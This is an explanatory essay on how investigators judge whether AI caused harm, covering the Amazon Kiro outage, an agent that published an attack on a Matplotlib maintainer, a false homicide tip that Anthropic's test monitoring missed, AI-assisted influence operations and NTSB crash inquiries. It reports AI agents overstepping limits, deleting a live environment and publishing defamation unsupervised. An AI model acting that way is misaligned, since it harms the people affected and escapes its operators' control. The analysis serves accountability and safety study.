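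The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the company's notice to 7 October, which makes the delay 81 days, closer to three months than two. If a detective had followed up the tip in August, nobody in the department would have had reason to suspect an AI. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

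### "User error, not AI error"

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. They said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

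Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

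The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Neither disputes that Kiro was involved, but they disagree about responsibility and causation. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro's involvement was a "coincidence". Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but on this occasion it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad.

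Amazon has a good case that its staff were responsible, since they should not have given the agent that much access. Its claim that the cause was "not AI" is harder to defend. Excessive permissions allow someone to delete an environment but don't make anyone do it. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete it, and the outage required both that choice and the permissions. How much Kiro's judgement contributed depends largely on what the engineer had asked for. It was a large part of the problem if the request was for a small repair, but only a minor part if the request could hardly be carried out any other way.

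Amazon's denial of a second event is also ambiguous. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, quotes the company as saying that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's later statement is consistent with this if it denies only that the second event affected AWS, but many readers will have understood it to mean that there was no second event.

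Amazon sells Kiro, so it gains from blaming the permissions, though this also meant admitting a security lapse by its own staff. The motives of the four unnamed sources are unknown. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Without that report, others accepted one side's account. The headline of CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* presents Amazon's denial as a confirmation. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the problem was that its permissions allowed them.

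### Checks that would help

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models on different terms. For a review in 2025, METR (2025) had access to non-public evidence and could judge whether the company's redactions were justified, and it found that on balance they were. The following spring, after seeing further private material, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review in October 2026, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted its text or vetoed its publication.

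Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers disclosed the terms. But a veto weakens a favourable review even if it is never used, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one. Reviewers of a public attribution should be free to publish their conclusions, with redactions limited to victims' details and working attack methods.

Investigators also need enough access. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. Anthropic's agreement with METR on Anthropic's own break-ins partly meets these requests. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents,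 and lets employees share confidential information.

A fairly small check would have made the GTG-1002 percentage meaningful. A reviewer could have drawn 200 of the attackers' logged actions at random and counted how many Claude took without a person choosing or approving that step. If the result were 85%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The reviewer could have published that figure and the counting rule without revealing any commands. In Amazon's case, an outsider with Kiro's session log could report what the engineer had asked for and whether anyone saw the plan to delete the environment before it ran.

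Some claims also need records from outside the company, as the police showed with their tip form. Claude's logs alone can't show who employed the hackers behind GTG-1002. Anthropic says other companies already have its indicators. Any of those companies with files on Chinese state groups could announce whether the infrastructure matches, without naming a victim.

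## What would show that AI ran an influence operation?

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour. AI companies can see who asked their models for propaganda, but they can't see most of what happens next, including who posts the text, whether anyone paid for the work, and whether anyone reads it. People who say that AI ran such an operation often have evidence for only one of four findings.

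| Finding | Good evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the content | Developer logs that match published posts word for word | Who posted it, and whether anyone read it |
| Software ran the accounts | Platform records of how each account logged in and posted | Whether that software was an AI agent or a simple script |
| A named sponsor paid | Contracts, bank transfers, a client's instructions | What the sponsor knew about the methods |
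| It changed what people did | A comparison between people who saw it and similar people who didn't | Whether using AI made any difference |

A user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts. That proves the first finding for those tweets. But OpenAI could not confirm how the text reached the accounts, so people may have pasted it in by hand.

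### Who wrote the posts?

Some AI tools add a provenance mark to what they produce, either as signed data attached to the file or as a watermark hidden in the content. A valid mark is strong evidence that the tool was used, but the lack of one is little evidence that AI wasn't used, because a screenshot doesn't include the attached data and many models that people run on their own computers add no mark.

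Detectors instead estimate from the style of a text whether a model wrote it. Their measured error rates vary widely. When OpenAI released a detector in January 2023, it reported that the detector caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The company also warned that the detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, which include most social media comments, and withdrew it that July. Also in 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to AI. This is a serious weakness in a search for foreign propaganda, because many innocent commenters will be writing in a second language.

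Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, found in 2025 that the best commercial detector of AI-written text made almost no errors on medium and long passages. An executive at Blackbird.AI, a firm that tracks disinformation, thought reliable detectors were unlikely ever to exist, as quoted in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, but that now looks too pessimistic for longer texts. Even so, a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms if AI wrote few of the posts, as with tests for AI agents.

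Operators also edit the text. In two operations described in its February report, OpenAI found published articles that matched ChatGPT's output except that the dashes often associated with AI writing were gone. In one article, on a Ghanaian news site, removing the dashes left a garbled sentence. A detector might have missed these articles, but OpenAI could compare them with its own logs.

Those logs cover only the company's own models. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the report on several websites. The posts they found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and the user's reports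 mentioned Chinese models running on the operation's own machines. OpenAI therefore had good evidence of the plan and of people carrying it out, but could not tell how much of the content AI had made.

### Coordinated is not the same as automated

Investigators often find evidence of coordination before they learn what software was used. One operation in the February report defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. It used six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. All six were created over the same two days in October 2025, and the pages that showed a location had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. This is strong evidence that the pages were connected. But the operators had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account, which suggests that people were doing much of the work.

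OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) provides better evidence of automation. It describes users in China who asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions there. Such code could run accounts without any AI. To show that AI was in charge, an investigator would need records of a model deciding what the accounts did. Anthropic described a case close to this in 2025, in which the operators of a commercial service had Claude decide when more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The operators still chose the clients and the political aims.

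### Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, people faced the opposite problem. Only AI agents were meant to post there, and some of them seemed to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. Daily Dot reported that Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

However, people could tell their agents what to write, or post without one. *Humans can post on moltbook* explains that anyone could send a post straight to the site with a few lines of code. The number of accounts was also a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Creekside Notes' *Moltbook and the Illusion of AI Society* (2026) cites a security analysis that tied about 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

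Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence in the timing of posts. Agents built with OpenClaw, a popular free program, check Moltbook at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posts in a fairly steady rhythm. That rhythm is disrupted when a person tells the agent to post immediately. According to Creekside Notes, 54.8% of the accounts with enough posts to judge had the irregular timing that suggests human prompting, 15.3% had the regular timing of an agent left alone, and the other 30% fell in between.

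Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but the results for individual stories are less decisive. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* quotes the breakdown of six viral episodes: three came from accounts that posted at irregular intervals, one was mixed, and two came from accounts with too few posts to judge. A safer conclusion is that nobody had traced a viral story to a clearly autonomous agent.

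Timing can mislead, because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals, and an agent that posts on schedule may be following detailed orders about what to say. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* judged the 1,000 most popular posts mainly by their writing style and found that people had probably written two thirds of them. Li's method answers a different question, so the similar results don't necessarily confirm each other. If someone pastes a chatbot's text into Moltbook, the style correctly points to AI as the writer, and the timing correctly points to a person as the poster.

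### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account that was plainly using AI. Willison (2026) recounts that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh wrote that an agent "of unknown ownership" had "autonomously" written and published the attack.

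He was right to leave open who owned the agent, but at that point he had little more evidence about whether it had acted on its own. A person could have told the agent to write the post, or written it and published it from the agent's account. The speed of the reply and the agent's known software made an autonomous response plausible but didn't rule out either possibility.

An anonymous operator came forward later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to software projects by itself. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised. His account supports Shambaugh's description, but he would have reason to give it even if he had ordered the post. The session logs, if complete, could settle whether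 he did. Each AI company could corroborate only part of them, because the operator had switched between models from different providers.

If the operator's account is true, the agent chose to attack Shambaugh, but the operator is still responsible for letting it publish unsupervised. Some journalists' coverage of the story included AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*.

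### Origin and sponsor

OpenAI's threat reports are usually more specific about where an operation came from than about who ordered it. In the Rudnev case, OpenAI wrote that parts of the activity "very likely originated" in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that others "likely" came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. These phrases resemble the intelligence agencies' terms for likelihood, but OpenAI gives no percentages for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is vaguer when it describes influence attempts as "potentially linked with Russia and Iran", a claim that almost no evidence could refute.

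The June 2026 report describes two groups of accounts that likely came from China. OpenAI judged that the first group's operators probably worked at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group used vocabulary typical of Chinese public security officials, but OpenAI wrote that it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". However, the report's title calls both operations "PRC-linked", and many readers will take this to mean that Beijing ordered them.

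OpenAI also had a stake in this case. The first group criticised the data centres that AI companies need, and the second was connected to accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. The company disclosed that it was a target and published screenshots of the posts, which outsiders can check. They can't check the prompts on which it based its judgement about who employed the operators.

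Financial records are better evidence of a sponsor, but only if they show a payment. The Rybar user had ChatGPT translate a list of services and edit a proposal for election interference in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. This is evidence that someone wanted to sell such a campaign, but OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. In the Rudnev case, OpenAI connected the Pakistani activity to "a for-hire actor" without naming a client. Rudnev stood to benefit, but a follower could have paid for it without telling him.

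Sometimes an offer of payment exposes the sponsor without technical evidence. The newsletter Obsolete describes how a group called Build American AI offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. She reported on the campaign for *WIRED* instead.

### Measuring the effect

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a message has spread. Category 1 activity stays on one platform. In Category 3, the message has reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 it has reached mainstream media. Category 6 is for operations that provoke a policy response or include a call for violence.

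| Operation and date of report | Main use of ChatGPT | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low 3 |
| Rybar, February 2026 | Translations, posts and batches of comments | High 3 |
| Rudnev, February 2026 | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| "No Bell" (Africa), February 2026 | Long articles and social media posts | Low 4 |
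| "Dark Clark" (Latin America), October 2026 | Internal reports to a superior | 5 |

The operation with the highest grade had the least AI-made content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how Russians used a research centre as a front in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators making campaign material with its models, though there were exceptions, including fake leaked documents. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operation mostly used a chatbot for office paperwork, so "AI-enabled" overstates AI's role.

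The fake think tank in August was similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote posts advertising the institute's website but none of the articles on it. Investigators checked 36 articles credited to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another article called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", after a Slavic word for "traffic light", which suggested machine translation. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but this clue was in text that ChatGPT hadn't written.

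Six operations that one company happened to catch cannot show whether AI makes propaganda more or less effective. The Rybar tweets allow a better comparison because all six tweets came from one prompt. One was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and had more than 150,000 views, while another was posted by an account with 827 followers and had 57 views. Audience size therefore probably mattered much more than whether AI wrote the text.

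Follower counts can also mislead. In another case, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers that had tweeted for three days in 2014 and then stopped until mid-2024. Someone had probably taken over the account and inherited followers who had not chosen to follow its new owner. Operators' own claims of success are even less reliable, because operators are often trying to impress a superior.

None of these figures shows that anyone changed their mind. To show that, researchers would need to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, and usually only the platforms have the data. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* turned the June findings into a claim about public opinion, although OpenAI had found no sign that the operation shifted it. The article also cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed a nearby data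 centre than a nearby nuclear power plant, so the operators had plenty of genuine opposition to imitate.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few Romanians had heard of weeks earlier, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the Interior Ministry and three intelligence and communications agencies. On 6 December, the court unanimously annulled the election.

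OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, quotes the objection of Romania's Constitutional Court to "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence". OSW presents this as a finding about Georgescu, but AP's *Romania's top court annuls the 1st round of presidential election* notes that the judges did not name him. They also criticised the campaign's undisclosed funding. According to BTA's *Presidential Election Process Was Flawed throughout Its Duration, Romania's Constitutional Court Says* (2024), they held that candidates, parties and supporters must be open about using AI.

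That rule concerns disclosure. The court did not identify any video or post that AI had made, or explain what the AI had done. "Artificial intelligence" could even refer to TikTok's recommendation system, which selects videos for each user but doesn't make them.

The declassified notes contained much more about accounts and money. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, including nearly 800 that were created in 2016 and had done little since. One TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Thousands of dormant accounts becoming active at the same time is good evidence of coordination, but a person with a list of passwords and a simple script could do this without AI.

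The evidence about the sponsor was weaker. AP reported an allegation in the intelligence that Russia had organised a campaign. PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from a Polish research institute, calls the campaign "possibly supported by Russia" and then describes the case as "proof" of Russia's ability and willingness to interfere, which it can't be if Russia's support is only possible.

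Later in December, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party had paid for videos in which influencers described an ideal president without naming one, and commenters filled in Georgescu's name. The party denied meaning to help him. Russia could still have been involved, since other people could have run the 25,000 accounts or exploited the party's videos, but a single foreign sponsor did not pay for everything.

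It is also unknown how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu's sudden rise is consistent with an effective operation, but a candidate with real appeal could rise in the same way once TikTok users noticed him. Under the Breakout Scale's definitions, the annulment could put the campaign in the top category even if the campaign changed no votes.

*The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, calls the decision to annul Romania's election "extreme and deeply concerning" and asks what changed in the four days after the court had declined to annul the result. IFES's *The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment* points out that courts have usually annulled elections because of clear procedural errors or fraud. The undeclared money was closest to those grounds, and the claim about AI added little that anyone could check.

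### Blaming AI for genuine footage

Officials can also blame AI for something it didn't do by dismissing real footage as fake. On 1 September 2025, a video spread online of someone throwing a black bag out of a second-floor White House window. A White House official told TIME that it showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone". Hours later, President Trump said that the video was probably AI-generated and that the windows could not be opened.

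Trump's own staff had already explained who was in the video, which is strong evidence that it was real. He offered no analysis of the footage. Newsday reports that the White House did not respond when asked about the contradiction. It also quotes him as saying, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of falsely dismissing a true story as misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians, two from each party, making an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw the politician falsely claim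 that the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician accused political opponents of an attack. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

| How participants learned of the scandal | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are attacking me" |
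|---|---|---|
| Text, four studies combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

The numbers are changes in support, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. In the first study, 44% of people who read about the scandal but saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who read a false denial, the share fell to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile. In a separate study, claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising, and at least as well as a simple denial.

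It is less clear why the denials worked. In the last study, the share of participants who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but earlier studies, which asked a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief. Some people may simply have liked a politician who fought back. The denials had no measurable effect on trust in the media, which was already low.

These results suggest that Trump had little to gain by calling a video fake, but they may be out of date. The one denial that worked against video came in the later study, when far more participants had heard of deepfakes (realistic AI-made footage). Schiff and colleagues also suggest other explanations, including the election just before it and a different pool of participants. Convincing AI video has since become cheap and common, so viewers now have better reasons to believe such a denial, true or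 not.

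## How do investigators decide whether AI caused an accident?

Investigators often can't check a theory about an accident against a motive, as they can with an attack or propaganda, and the people and companies closest to the accident all have reasons to blame one another. In many countries, an independent body that can't punish anyone investigates transport accidents. In the United States, that body is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident and major accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Its method is much older than self-driving cars but has needed little change to deal with them.

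### Facts first, causes later

At a major accident, NTSB investigators work in groups, each responsible for one aspect of the investigation. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, a form that outside participants must sign, explains that each group records its evidence in joint field notes. Every member signs the notes before leaving the scene, and those who disagree add their objections. This makes it harder for a participant to give a different account once a lawsuit begins. Investigators send flight recorders to Washington as quickly as possible. According to AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations*, they can also inspect a company's files and computer data, and can obtain subpoenas and court orders for more.

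The Board then publishes information in a fixed order. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, a preliminary report comes out about a month after an accident. It contains facts but no analysis, and the Board asks journalists not to guess at the cause from it. When the fact-gathering ends, the Board opens a public file of interview transcripts, laboratory reports and other documents. Only the final report names a cause. The Board aims to complete the whole investigation in 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

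Safety recommendations don't have to wait that long. If investigators find a dangerous fault in the first week, the Board can urge every operator to fix it without deciding whether it caused this accident.

The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it relies on companies for expertise. *The Party System*, published by the NTSB, explains how it makes a company, such as an aircraft manufacturer, a "party" to the investigation. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts and check the factual reports. They take no part in the analysis, though the company can propose findings, which become public. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, withhold relevant information, or comment publicly on the cause before the NTSB adopts its final report. OpenAI had much more freedom during the outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion, and published its own account on the same day as the reviewers.

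The purpose of NTSB investigations, under *Title 49* of the federal regulations, is to prevent similar accidents. They have no opposing sides and don't determine anyone's "rights, liabilities or blame", according to NAAA's *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide for crop-dusting pilots. If an accident turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take over. US law bars using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but the underlying facts can be used.

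There are two good reasons to separate safety inquiries from inquiries into guilt. A mechanic is more likely to admit skipping a check if the person asking isn't trying to convict him. And investigators looking for guilt can stop when they find a guilty person, but safety investigators must also find out why the check was so easy to skip.

The final report states a "probable cause" and usually some contributing factors. The probable cause is the Board's judgement of what best explains the accident, given without a percentage or level of confidence. The term is unrelated to the "probable cause" that American police need for an arrest.

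### Would it have happened anyway?

The basic test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the AI's action, with everything else the same. If it wouldn't have, the action was a cause. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test.

To apply the test, investigators must decide what to put in the AI's place. Suppose a self-driving car brakes too late and hits someone. A better-designed system would have stopped in time, but an average human driver would have been going faster and hit the person harder. The software caused the injury when compared with the better system, but not when compared with the driver. Both answers can be correct, and a company will naturally prefer the second, so anyone who says AI did or didn't cause an accident should explain what they are comparing it with.

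An accident can have several causes because it may happen only if several things go wrong, as was apparently the case with the Amazon outage. Each is fully a cause, because the accident wouldn't have happened without it. "User error, not AI error" wrongly implies that the more one cause contributed, the less another did.

The test can also mislead. If the backup agent at the hospital and a second intruder had each encrypted the same files at the same moment, removing either one would have left the files encrypted, and the test would wrongly clear both. Investigators must then ask whether each would have been enough by itself. In other cases the test finds too many causes, since it would count building a road as a cause of every crash on it. The NTSB's purpose helps here by directing attention to the causes that somebody could change before the next accident.

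### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat.

The next day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode", human or automated, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Moir had watched the car's video and suspected that Uber was not at fault, though she called her view preliminary. But the car also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and neither needs street lighting.

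Their data, which the NTSB described in a preliminary report that May and in more detail in 2019, contradicted her. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

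At about 43 miles an hour, the car covered more than 100 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A hard stop from that speed takes about 30 metres, and a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels about 30 more before braking. Software that correctly interpreted the sensor data could have stopped the car with plenty of room. An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop too, although she might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did. Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash.

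In November 2019, the Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

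The software clearly passes the but-for test. The Board describes its failures at length in the findings, and the probable cause statement attributes them to the company that had not assessed the risk. That is sensible for an agency that wants to change how companies behave, but someone who read only the probable cause would conclude that a human caused the crash and the AI didn't. The absence of the word "software" from a probable cause is therefore poor evidence that software played no part.

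### Tesla's true but partial account

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation. On 30 March it published a blog post saying that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, that he had a clear view of the barrier, and that he had received warnings earlier in the drive to hold the wheel.

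The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation on 12 April for releasing information without approval. Tesla said it had already withdrawn because the rules would have kept it from telling the public about Autopilot's safety.

Tesla had a point, since a company may have to put up with false rumours about its product for a year or two. But the rules allow a party to send safety information to its customers if the lead investigator approves the text first. The NTSB's preliminary report in June also supports the restriction. It showed that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that Autopilot had steered left towards the barrier and then sped up. Tesla's facts were accurate, but readers who had only those facts would have blamed Huang.

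In February 2020, the Board listed Autopilot first among the causes. It found that the system had steered the car out of its lane because of its limitations, and that Huang had failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the system. Ineffective monitoring of the driver also contributed. Both crashes involved a software failure and a distracted person, but the Board named the software first in this one and the person first in the other, so the order in which it names causes is not a reliable measure of how much each contributed.

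### Present practice

The NTSB still works this way. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The next day, President Trump suggested, without evidence, that diversity hiring at the aviation regulator was to blame. The Board's preliminary report on 11 March gave no cause. But investigators had found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years, and the Board issued an urgent recommendation that same day to keep helicopters off the route when certain runways were in use.

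The Board issued its warning six weeks after the accident and announced its conclusion after a year, in January 2026. The causes included a helicopter route placed too close to a runway approach, the regulator's failure to act on its own data, too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear.

AI played no part in that collision, but the Board is now investigating cases in which it did. In January 2026, it opened an investigation of Waymo's driverless taxis after they repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. On the usual timetable, the Board would issue its finding between January 2027 and January 2028.

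### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

No such body examined the incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, in which US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the planned operation, officials looked into the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

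Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other and circulated within the military.

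The sources are anonymous, and some parts of the story have more sources than others. The extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attributes the plan to intercept the ship to four people. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were already in the air. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but Slashdot's headline states that person's opinion as fact. The claim about war also depends on a prediction of how China would have responded.

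The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment either. Their silence neither confirms nor refutes the story. Four sources make it reasonable to believe that something close to this happened, though all four could have learned about the chatbot from the same internal inquiry. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, so outsiders can't check how large the error was.

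If the account is right, AI was involved but had almost no autonomy, because a person asked the question, wrote up the answer and sent it on. CNN's story, as the other outlets relay it, does not identify the model. The causal test produces a different kind of result for each stage.

| Stage | Reported failure | Would forces have prepared to board without it? | Evidence that would help to settle it |
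|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Misidentified the cargo | Probably not, unless other intelligence also suggested nuclear parts | The analyst's question, the full answer and the manifest |
| Analyst | Put the answer into a standard report, apparently without adequate checks | Probably not | What the analyst checked, and what the unit's rules required |
| Review | Let the report circulate and planning begin before anyone examined its basis | Perhaps not, if a reviewer would have spotted the error | Who approved the report, and whether they knew about the AI |

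The first row may be unfair to the chatbot. If the analyst asked a leading question, or the intercepts were wrong, a good model could have given the same answer. The chatbot's answer may also have included caveats that were lost when the analyst used AI to reformat it. The session records, if they were kept, would show this.

The analyst's part is easier to judge. Few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even a fairly reliable chatbot is likely to be wrong when it identifies one. The analyst needed independent support for the claim before putting it in a report. If the report had said that the identification came from a chatbot, in line with the US rules on describing sources, someone might have checked it earlier.

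The review process did eventually stop the operation, but officials examined the basis of the report only after the military had begun to act on it. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. In January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had published a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". An investigator would want to ask whether anyone pressed this analyst to use a chatbot, though the strategy doesn't show that anyone did.

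### The moral crumple zone

News coverage of the ship mostly blamed AI. The opposite mistake is to blame the nearest person, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company that made it.

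One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested to the operators that it was closed, because the light only showed whether the valve had been sent the signal to close. Early accounts blamed the operators. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and suddenly had to do so with unreliable readings.

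The Tempe case fits this pattern in part. In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They later charged Vasquez, and no one else, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Yet Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. Uber could have known that people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails.

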